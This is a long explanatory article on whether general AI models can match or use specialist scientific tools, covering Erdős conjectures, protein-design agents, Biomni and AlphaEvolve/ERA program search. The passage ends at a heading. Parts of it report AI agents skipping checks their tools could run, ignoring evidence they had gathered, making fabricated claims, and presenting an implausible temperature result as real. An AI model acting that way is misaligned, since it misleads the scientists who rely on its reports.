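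Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, with no human guidance. It could write and run programs and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate checker then confirmed that the submission proved exactly the stated conjecture and assumed nothing extra.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 altogether, brought Astra's total to five. Most of the remaining conjectures had two to five more attempts each, without success.

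One of the five was the oldest on the list, dating from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 will do for *n* = 4. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that such savings are limited, so that the largest number *N* always satisfies

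$$N \geq c \cdot 2^n$$

for some fixed *c* above zero. The best construction anyone had found got *N* down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, provided the set is large enough, so no such *c* exists. The successful attempt cost $405, which put it over the benchmark's budget, so it does not count towards the two.

Astra's score of 3% is more impressive than it sounds, because the conjectures had resisted mathematicians for decades. It may also understate Astra's ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly when Lean's library lacks the background results. But the problems are skewed towards subjects that Erdős and Bloom like, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating them as a sample of all mathematics. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between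 them solved 17 of the 68 problems (Epoch AI, 2026).

Controlled tests like this one deserve more weight than announcements, which seldom mention failures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, up to June 2026, AI activity on Erdős problems included more literature searches, formalisations and collaborations with people than solutions by AI alone. Liu lists far larger claims since then, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician working with Claude announced on 20 November 2026. Liu's notes record no independent confirmation of the proof, so it would be rash to base an argument on it yet.

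### Why mathematics suited general models

Mathematicians publish their results as text and can prove them without experiments. Many problems have exact answers that software can check, and Lean can check proofs for the others. Developers can therefore train a general model on mathematics roughly the way AlphaZero trained on chess, with software marking each attempt. The model can also search for a solution by writing out one approach, abandoning it and trying another. Astra worked for 15 hours on one of its two benchmark solutions.

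Outsiders can only guess how much each of these contributed. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) and alignment, but doesn't say how much each one mattered.

Protein structure lacks most of these conditions, since both the training data and the final check come from laboratories. Chess is more puzzling, because it has a perfect scorer and unlimited practice, yet general models still play it far worse than engines do. This is probably because AI companies have little reason to pay for chess training when Stockfish is free. They gain much more from a model that can do mathematics or write software. Progress is uneven even in those two fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record 170 on its index of mathematical ability, but only 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

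General models have also absorbed only part of a mathematician's job. FrontierMath Erdős supplies the questions, and no scorer exists for whether a question is worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the statements of crucial lemmas much harder than proving them.

### Will general models absorb the rest?

People who expect general models to absorb the skills of specialist tools often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Built-in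 knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper.

The bitter lesson is a weaker claim than many people think. The general methods Sutton had in mind are search and learning. AlphaZero is one of the purest examples of both, yet each of its networks plays a single game, so one can accept the lesson and still train a separate network for every task. The lesson is also less useful where data is scarcer than computation. Programs can generate endless data from the rules of a game, and speech and images are easy to record, but protein structures have to be measured in experiments, which more computing power doesn't replace.

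In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argue for specialist AI. They want the field to give up on AGI and aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at any human task, and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They argue that, with a fixed budget, a system devoted to one task should outperform a system that divides its resources among many. Training on several tasks can also improve performance on one while making another worse. They agree with Sutton that designers will need to know less and less about proteins, but expect a protein-folding system to keep gaining from working only on proteins. For jobs that need several skills, they would combine specialists, an idea close to Eric Drexler's proposal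 for many separate AI services.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the premise that human intelligence isn't general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those. The dispute is mostly about the word "general" and matters little for whether a language model can match AlphaFold.

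A more damaging objection is that the "No Free Lunch" theorem they use has little bearing on scientific problems. Under the theorem, no algorithm beats every other when results are averaged over all possible problems, but nearly all of those problems are patternless noise. The problems scientists care about have a lot in common, so what a model learns from one can help with another. That is probably why Astra beat specialist chemical models on five of six tasks when given only 60 measurements.

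General models also do well on the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general model might match a specialist by developing specialised parts internally. This makes their position hard to refute, because they could describe any winning general model as a collection of specialists. The point about budgets still holds, and it is most convincing for tasks like chess, where data is unlimited and knowledge from elsewhere adds little.

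A middle course is to leave the model general and specialise the software around it. Liu describes a system called Rethlas, in which one copy of a model writes a proof and a second copy checks it without knowing how the first produced it. On one problem, Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct proof in 44 minutes, whereas GPT-5.5 Pro by itself had produced a wrong one. Liu helped build Rethlas and chose the examples, so they don't show how often this approach works. Liu expects stronger models to make some of the added software unnecessary, and a later system called Pharos has already dropped several parts of its predecessor.

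Some people online claim that current AI can be any two of interesting, superhuman and general, but not all three. "Interesting" here means producing something new and useful, and "general" means drawing on understanding that carries over between fields. AlphaFold is interesting and superhuman but not general. The claim described AI well a few years ago, but it is hard to reconcile with Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture. The result was new, no person had managed it in 95 years, and it came from a model that people also use for email. One could reply that Astra is not superhuman at mathematics as a whole, since it failed on 63 of the 68 conjectures. But that reply is about average performance, and a single discovery can matter to science whatever the average is.

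The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, thinks that AI became superintelligent some time ago. Computers already had superhuman speed and memory, and language models have added roughly human-level language and reasoning. Together, they can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and work on a thousand problems without getting bored. Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that people would never go through 1,000 problems to find the 12 easiest, which is roughly what AI has been doing.

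Smith is right that breadth and speed can produce discoveries without any exceptional insight. But they produce mistakes just as readily, and somebody has to find them. Lean can do much of that checking in mathematics, but most sciences have no comparable tool. "Superintelligence" is a strange word for AI when, as Smith concedes, it isn't yet clear whether AI is speeding up science. Smith also concedes that its abilities remain uneven and that much of the recent flood of AI-assisted papers looks like low-quality work.

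### Why call a tool for a task the model can do?

Even a general model that had absorbed a specialist's skill would often do better to call the specialist. Suppose an attempt at a problem costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that checking the answer is free. The expected cost of a correct answer is then

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

For Astra on the Erdős conjectures, that is $300 divided by 2/68, or about $10,000. No cheaper tool exists for those problems, and $10,000 may be a small amount to pay for an important theorem. In chess, Stockfish chooses a move in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer and is more likely to be right than a language model. A language model that learned to play equally well would still cost far more per move.

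Models already use tools this way in mathematics. Epoch AI lets them run Python programs during FrontierMath, with libraries for algebra and number theory, so a model can leave long calculations to software that doesn't make arithmetic errors. Tools can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an older comparison by Epoch AI, reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model solved.

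A general model is sometimes the better choice. For a chemist with only a few dozen molecules to assess, training and testing a specialist model would take longer than the assessment itself.

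## What happens when a generalist model calls specialist tools?

A generalist model with specialist tools can turn a plain-English request about a scientific problem into candidates worth testing in a laboratory. In an October 2026 study, such a pairing produced nine proteins that bind a disease-related target for which nobody had reported a designed binder before. But the generalist often skips checks its tools could run, so people still have to verify the results.

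In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du describes the arrangement as a partnership. Language models act as scientists, reading the literature and proposing experiments. Specialist models act as simulators, learning from data how some part of the physical world behaves. Du argues that biology needs both because, unlike physics, it has no short list of equations from which a model could deduce an answer.

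### Designing a protein that binds a target

A binder is a protein that attaches to one particular target, usually another protein. Many drugs work by binding, so biologists often want a new binder for a given target. Once a person has chosen the target, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | What the generalist model decides | What the tool works out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | which part of the target to aim for, and what sort of binder might fit there | nothing yet |
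| Design | how to describe the binder in the request | the positions of the atoms and the sequence of amino acids |
| Structure prediction | which designs to check | the likely shape of binder and target together, with a confidence score |
| Filtering | which scores matter and which designs to keep | the scores themselves |
| Revision | what to change in the next request | a new set of designs |

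Laboratory tests of the surviving designs come last. The details vary between systems. *AutoBinder Agent* (2026) links four tools in a chain, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the final structures. In *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), one agent picks the target region and the binder's general fold, while other agents run the design tools and report what worked.

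Most design tools accept only a few kinds of input. According to *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026), RFdiffusion builds a binder's backbone from the target's structure and, optionally, a list of sites on the target that the binder should contact. ProteinMPNN then chooses a sequence to fit that backbone. An agent can't give these tools an idea that their inputs can't express. Lee, Li and colleagues therefore trained Prompteina, a design model that accepts ordinary English (*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, 2026). They trained it on 1.8 million protein structures paired with more than 50 million captions.

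The team tried it on GM2A, a protein involved in a group of hereditary diseases. An agent researched the target and wrote descriptions of possible binders, and Prompteina generated structures to match. The team tested 89 designs in the laboratory, and nine bound to GM2A. An earlier campaign by another group had found no binders. The strongest of the nine had an apparent dissociation constant of 107 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). That is a useful starting point, though antibody drugs often bind a hundred times more tightly.

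The agent's contribution is harder to judge. In computer tests on 20 targets, the same agent wrote the specifications for every design model, and Prompteina came out ahead on at least 13. This shows that Prompteina is a good tool, but not how the agent's specifications compare with an expert's. Letting the agent revise its requests did improve the designs more than using the same budget for independent attempts, and the gains were largest with Prompteina.

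Generalist models have so far added little to filtering. In *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote rules for combining several scores into one ranking. Average recall, the share of true binders that make a shortlist of ten, was 0.589 across ten targets with GPT-4o's rules and 0.571 with the best single score. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might write better rules.

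By 2023, chemists had connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and, in some experiments, to robotic equipment, in two systems called ChemCrow and Coscientist. The practice is now routine at some companies. The trade magazine R&D World reported in June 2026 that chemists and protein engineers at Boltz, which develops models of biological molecules, run those models mainly through agents such as Claude and Codex.

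### Agent Rosetta

Rosetta is a long-established suite of programs for modelling proteins. It estimates the energy of a structure, largely from physics, and searches for changes that lower it. Because Rosetta needs little training data, it can handle amino acids beyond the 20 standard ones, which most specialist AI models can't. But it is hard to use, because scientists write their protocols in a specialised language, RosettaScripts, and a protocol can run for days before they know whether it worked.

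Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, put a language model in charge of the program. The user supplies a starting structure and a written brief, and the agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It receives a summary of the current designs, including their energy and how well their cores are packed, and a table of what it has already tried.
2. It chooses one of three actions: change the amino acids, adjust the backbone, or go back to an earlier step.
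3. The surrounding software supplies instructions for that action, and the agent fills in the settings.
4. Rosetta carries out the action in parallel to produce 128 candidates, and the software takes the best ones forward. If the action fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

The surrounding software was essential because prompting alone often failed. The language models had general knowledge of Rosetta but couldn't reliably write its code. In one case, the agent wrote a rule that was supposed to penalise designs with more than five prolines (proline is an amino acid) but rewarded extra prolines. Agents often failed to detect such mistakes, and longer instructions helped only slightly.

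Teneggi and colleagues measured the problem by asking models for nine common types of rule, ten times each. GPT-5 did best, with about 70% correct. The team then invented a simpler notation, which a short program translates into Rosetta's own, and every model scored at least 98.88% with it. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the original notation better. Still, this easy change to the tool improved results more than a better model would have.

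In the main comparison with specialist models, Agent Rosetta had to find sequences that would fold into eight given shapes. The average gap between predicted fold and target was within 0.2 ångströms of the gaps for ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen. ProteinMPNN did slightly better in a second check with AlphaFold 3, with a gap of 0.5 ångströms against the agent's 0.8, while simulations of the proteins' movement showed no significant difference in stability. Since ProteinMPNN costs almost nothing to run, there is little reason to use the agent for this task.

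Teneggi and colleagues also claim that the agent matches human experts, which is too strong. They compared it with fixed Rosetta scripts meant to represent a scientist's first few days of work. A scientist would look at the results and adjust the script for each protein, as the agent did.

The results with a non-standard amino acid are more interesting, because the specialist models can't compete there. The agent had to place one modified tryptophan in the core of each of four proteins without disrupting the fold. With GPT-5, it succeeded more often than the human-written script. On the hardest protein, the agent succeeded in about 14.5% of designs and the script in none. In simulations of the other three, the agent's designs also kept their shape better, drifting by a median of 2.6 ångströms compared with 3.1 for the script's.

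The team chose this amino acid partly because AlphaFold 3 can model it, which let them check the designs. All the checks in this study were computational. The agent would be most valuable for amino acids that no AI model can handle, but checking those designs would require laboratory experiments.

### The Virtual Lab

Researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub made and tested nanobodies designed by their Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents described in *Nature* in July 2025. Nanobodies are small antibody-like proteins, and these were meant to bind new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent, the principal investigator, directs the others, which include specialists in fields such as immunology and a critic that looks for mistakes.

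*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. The protein language model ESM rated possible mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would fit against the viral protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted combination of these scores produced 92 candidates. In the laboratory, more than 90% of them were soluble, and two gained the ability to bind recent variants.

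People wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*. That figure understates their role, since they also posed the question, gave guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work. Only two of the 92 nanobodies succeeded, a modest yield that is hard to interpret without a human team using the same tools for comparison. The nanobodies are also far from being drugs, because a nanobody can attach to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

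### Biomni

*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of biology. It gives a language model access to 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. For each request, the agent selects the resources it needs, drafts a plan, and writes and runs code that connects them. *Science* published the research in July 2026, but the results below come from the 2025 preprint.

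On questions that required searching biological databases, Biomni answered 74.4% correctly, almost the same as human experts (74.7%) and well above a general coding agent (40.8%). The team had refined its tools beforehand using 45 questions from the same benchmark. On 52 very hard biomedical questions, without any such preparation, Biomni scored 17.3%, compared with 6.0% for the underlying language model. The tools helped a lot, but Biomni still got most of these questions wrong.

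The most convincing test involved cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells can copy. Biomni wrote protocols for ten cloning tasks, as did a trainee and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each protocol judged Biomni's to be as accurate and complete as the postdoc's, and found the trainee's often incomplete. A scientist then followed a Biomni protocol exactly for a separate task, and both samples that were sequenced contained the intended DNA.

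People did much of the work behind these results. Human experts verified the tools before Biomni could use them, and a scientist did the bench work. For one complicated genetic analysis, a scientist also wrote the agent detailed instructions. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 scientists used Biomni in its first nine months, and that users can review its plan and intervene at any point. They have good reason to do so, because the medical reference service epocrates reports that Biomni can produce plausible but wrong results, and that Biomni's developers stress the need for a scientist to verify its output.

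### What the tools add

In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, Wagen argues that agents should keep using scientific tools no matter how capable the agents become. Wagen develops chemistry simulation software for a living and admits to some bias. One reason is that tools store expertise. An agent can work out how to prepare a protein for simulation, but doing so from scratch every time takes a lot of computation and gives it many chances to choose a wrong setting.

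Tools also catch errors, because they provide a check from outside the language model. An agent may conclude that a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein. A docking program, which models the molecule in the pocket, can show that the molecule is too big. Wagen compares this to the automatic checks that catch trivial mistakes in AI-written code.

Calling specialist tools also saves computation. Claude can predict NMR measurements, which chemists use to identify molecules, about as well as some standard commercial software. Wagen would still rather use a small dedicated model, which runs faster and is easier to improve with new data. Tool calls also leave a record that scientists can read, since they already know what each tool is for.

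There is good evidence that tools also improve results. *VibeProteinBench* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on analysing, modifying and designing proteins, and tools raised every model's score on all three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved the most at designing new proteins, from 11.4% to 23.8%, but still failed more than three-quarters of the time. These scores also rest on computer predictions of how the proteins would behave.

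None of this shows that a generalist with tools is better than a specialist system for the same job. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, calls the combination "a design hypothesis rather than a demonstrated optimum". Agent Rosetta performed about as well as ProteinMPNN on standard proteins, which supports that caution.

### How errors accumulate

Checking matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance that the task succeeds is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A task with twelve steps that are each 95% reliable succeeds about 54% of the time.

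Now add a checker that catches a share *c* of the errors, and assume that the agent correctly fixes every error it catches. The chance of success becomes

$$P = \left(1 - e(1-c)\right)^n$$

A checker that catches four errors in five reduces the error rate at each step from 5% to 1%, which raises the success rate for 12 steps to 89%. Biomni took between 6 and 24 steps on its test tasks, so the effect over that range is worth seeing:

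| Steps | No checker | Checker catches four errors in five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 24 | 29% | 79% |

A better interface can have an even larger effect. An agent with GPT-5's 70% success rate in Rosetta's own notation would write twelve correct rules in a row about 1% of the time, compared with 87% at a success rate of 98.88%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If each of the 12 steps is 95% reliable, the overall success rate without a checker could range from 40%, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 95%, if they always occur together. Agent Rosetta's errors clustered to some extent, because the agent sometimes got stuck alternating between invalid commands.

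A bigger problem is that the checker may tend to miss the same errors that the agent makes. James Zou, who co-led the Virtual Lab, found its critic essential and credits it with reducing fabricated claims. But the critic was itself a language model, so it may have shared some of the other agents' misconceptions. Specialist tools can share weaknesses too. Prompteina was trained partly on structures that AlphaFold had predicted, so passing a check by AlphaFold is weaker evidence for a Prompteina design than passing a check by a tool with a separate source of data.

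### Blind spots and skipped checks

Calling a tool through a generalist model doesn't make the tool itself more accurate. AlphaFold 2 is still less accurate for proteins that have few known relatives. Wagen notes that docking is good at showing that a molecule is too big for a pocket but poor at predicting how strongly it will bind. Teneggi and colleagues warn that ESMFold, the structure predictor that guided their agent, may be inaccurate for designs unlike natural proteins. An agent may be able to write a new tool for such cases, but someone would then have to test where the new tool fails.

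Experienced scientists learn when to distrust a tool, but agents often don't check at all. Seo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review the records of their tool-using agents, and it found that 55.4% of runs ended with a sequence the agent had never checked structurally. In 29.5% of runs, the agent didn't assess how the binder and target fitted together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, predicted the structure of one binder in isolation, got a good confidence score, and submitted the design without testing it against the target. The score was probably a fine measure of confidence in the binder's own structure, but it didn't measure binding.

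Agents also ignore results they already have. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. Only 26% showed the agent revising a belief after evidence contradicted it. A language model labelled the records. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI, all now well behind the best, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents, but the problem is worth testing for.

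Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the choice of language model mattered far more than the software around it. This seems to contradict the Agent Rosetta results because the two studies tested different changes. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general ways of running an agent with the same tools, while Teneggi and colleagues changed the notation the agent had to write. A better notation can prevent coding errors without making an agent any more likely to take an unwelcome result seriously.

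Biomni's analysis of data from wearable sensors shows how easily a bad result can get through. A researcher gave it 458 files and asked for meaningful patterns in body temperature. Biomni inferred from glucose levels when people had eaten, and reported that their temperature rose after meals by 2.19°C on average and by as much as 15.56°C in one participant. A meal can't cause a rise of 15.56°C. The sensors measured skin temperature, so the likely cause is a faulty sensor or warmer surroundings, yet Huang and colleagues present the differences between participants as a sign of different metabolisms. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that Biomni finished in 40 minutes, and that Jure Leskovec, the senior researcher, thinks a person would have needed at least 60 hours. A person would probably have spent some of that time questioning the 15.56°C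 rise.

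## Can a generalist model build the specialist tools itself?

Generalist models can already build specialist tools when people give them a reliable way to score the results. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) wrote 40 programs for analysing single-cell data that beat every published method on a public leaderboard, and agents running Claude Opus 4.7 trained strong Connect Four players in three hours. None of these systems has produced anything comparable to AlphaFold, whose developers had to design a new network and relied on data that took laboratories decades to collect.

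### How a model searches for a program

Most of these systems run the same loop:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a scorer and a starting program, which can be crude.
2. The system picks an earlier program to improve and puts its code and score into a prompt.
3. A language model rewrites some or all of the code.
4. The scorer runs the new program and grades it.
5. The system stores the program with its score and goes back to step 2.

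After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the user gets the program with the best score. The language model doesn't have to learn anything along the way, because the progress accumulates in the stored programs. It can also be wrong most of the time. If one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement and the proposals are independent, the chance of finding at least one improvement in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

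That comes to 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. A good scorer throws out the rest.

Searching for a program that builds a mathematical object can work better than searching for the object directly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. A conventional search starts with a random network and adds or removes one line at a time, so it easily gets stuck on a mediocre answer. A search through programs is less likely to get stuck because a short program can describe the best answer, which is highly regular, but not most of the mediocre ones.

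For harder problems, the program can itself be a search method. The scorer runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and grades it on the best object it finds. A single slow call to the language model can then start a search through millions of candidates.

### Evolution and tree search

DeepMind published FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in *Nature* in January 2024. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid without three of them falling on a line. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in a 2025 paper of the same name. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA.

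| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | one function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines | a whole program |
| Attempts needed | millions | thousands | 300 to 1,000 before gains level off |
| Language model | small ones; larger ones didn't help | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What the model sees | previous solutions | several earlier programs, their scores and background material | one earlier program, its score and often a research idea |

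AlphaEvolve imitates biological evolution. It keeps a varied population of programs, including some that aren't the best so far, and shows the language model several at once so that a new program can combine their ideas.

ERA stores its programs in a tree, with each new version attached to the one it came from. Before every step, it gives each program *u* a priority and works on the program with the highest:

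$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

The rank term is larger for programs with better scores. |*T*| is the number of programs in the tree, *V*(*u*) is one plus the number of *u*'s descendants, and *N* is the sum of *V* over the whole tree. The constant *c*, which the team set to 1, controls how much the search favours programs with few descendants. If the tree has 100 programs and *N* is 400, a program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.10 and one with eight gets 0.02. When one line of programs stops improving, the search can return to any promising earlier program.

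This formula is a modified version of the one AlphaZero uses to choose moves. AlphaZero begins each simulation at the current position and works down the tree, but ERA can select any program in its tree directly, because the possible rewrites of a program can't be listed the way legal chess moves can. Unlike AlphaEvolve, ERA combines ideas by having a language model merge two methods into one description, then starting a new search from it.

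A simpler alternative to ERA is to request many independent programs and keep the best. Aygün and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks using five language models, allowing ERA 128 attempts and the simpler method 1,000. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. On flu forecasting with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its error was 72.70, compared with 92.39 for the simpler method. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the errors were 84.56 and 85.03, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The exception was GPT-5 on single-cell data, where the independent attempts were already so good that ERA's search added nothing.

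### Forty programs for single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Results from different laboratories vary for both technical and biological reasons, and scientists use "batch integration" programs to remove only the technical differences. OpenProblems, a public benchmark, grades these programs on 13 measures across six datasets. In July 2025 it covered 15 leading programs.

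The team tested ERA's programs on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells after ERA had improved them on a separate dataset. This guards against programs that do well only on the data used to select them. Of the 87 methods the team tried, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard.

| Where the idea came from | Methods tried | Beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| A published method, or no guidance | 11 | 6 |
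| A combination of two of those | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, which searches the literature | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

More than half of the methods in the first two rows succeeded, compared with 5 of the 21 that started from an AI research assistant's proposal. ERA was evidently better at implementing and combining ideas people had already published than at making new AI-generated ideas work.

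The best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard. It was a version of BBKNN, a method that links similar cells across batches. The decisive change came at attempt 429, when the program began running BBKNN on data that ComBat had already corrected. The team added this step to the published BBKNN by hand, and it helped there too. Both methods were already public, so this was a useful combination of existing methods. The comparison is limited because the leaderboard included only 15 of the nearly 300 tools that scientists have written for batch integration.

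### Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions

ERA faced a stronger baseline in epidemiology. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a project in which dozens of expert teams submit weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in 52 states and territories. The project merges these forecasts into an ensemble, historically the best forecast available. The score penalises inaccuracy, overconfidence and vagueness, so lower is better.

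Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts averaged 26 and the ensemble's averaged 29, a difference of about 10%. ERA chose a model for each forecast using the six weeks before it, so the choice didn't depend on results from the weeks being forecast. But the test was retrospective, and ERA may have had an advantage because it used data as it stood on 1 May 2025, while the human teams had to work with late and noisy figures as they came in.

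The better-known result, that 14 of ERA's models beat the ensemble, comes from a separate test with only three forecasting dates. The test covered 52 places, but forecast errors for different places over the same few weeks tend to be correlated, so the result is much weaker evidence than the season-long comparison. Ten of the 14 models combined the methods of two human teams.

*Nature* published the research on 19 May 2026. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that selected testers could use a prototype built with ERA. In April, Google Research (2026) had reported that the company's scientists were already using ERA in fields including cosmology and atmospheric monitoring.

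### AlphaEvolve's mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. An earlier specialist AI system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

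A saving of one multiplication matters because large matrices can be split into blocks and the same method used again on each block. For *n*×*n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to

$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792} \quad \text{instead of} \quad n^{\log_4 49} \approx n^{2.807}$$

For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, which allows six rounds of splitting, that is about 12% fewer multiplications.

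Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, mostly searches for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Some of the matched results may already be optimal. Some improvements were tiny, such as a change from 0.380926 to 0.380924 in a problem posed by Erdős.

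Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve again matched the literature in most cases and improved on it in several, but fell short of it in others. One success involved Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller sets than the best known in three, four and five dimensions. In one three-dimensional case, Google's Deep Think wrote a proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

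Expert advice made a large difference. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve had to leave as many points as possible out of a grid of *q*² points while keeping a certain property. Without help, it left out roughly *q* log *q*. The team then told it, without explaining how, that it was possible to leave out *q*^1.5, which is far more when *q* is large. AlphaEvolve quickly found constructions of that order and eventually matched the known result. It also always did better when its users were experts in the problem.

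Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach but would have taken people a lot of time, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That seems right for AlphaEvolve, but we can infer little from it about the newest language models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture by writing a proof.

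People outside Google can now use this approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google engineer Tamulevičius says AlphaEvolve is now generally available on the company's cloud service.

### How much is invention?

A higher score can come from a new idea or from better settings for an old one. To tell these apart, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each run lasting 100 rounds. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Edits to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise its score.

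The team then took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their numerical settings, testing 24 combinations for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases, tuning matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one geometry problem, it reached a score of 0.886, compared with 0.521 after 100 rounds of evolution. Language models are an inefficient way to adjust numbers, so someone running such a system would do well to stop it early and tune the numbers in the programs it has produced.

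The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

These findings don't explain away ERA's results. Aygün and colleagues optimised the settings of published single-cell methods before comparing them with ERA's programs, and ERA's were still better. The length of the run matters too, since a run of 100 rounds would have ended well before ERA found the idea at attempt 429. But the findings are a good reason to ask, whenever researchers report a record, how much of the improvement could have come from tuning alone.

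### A Connect Four player in three hours

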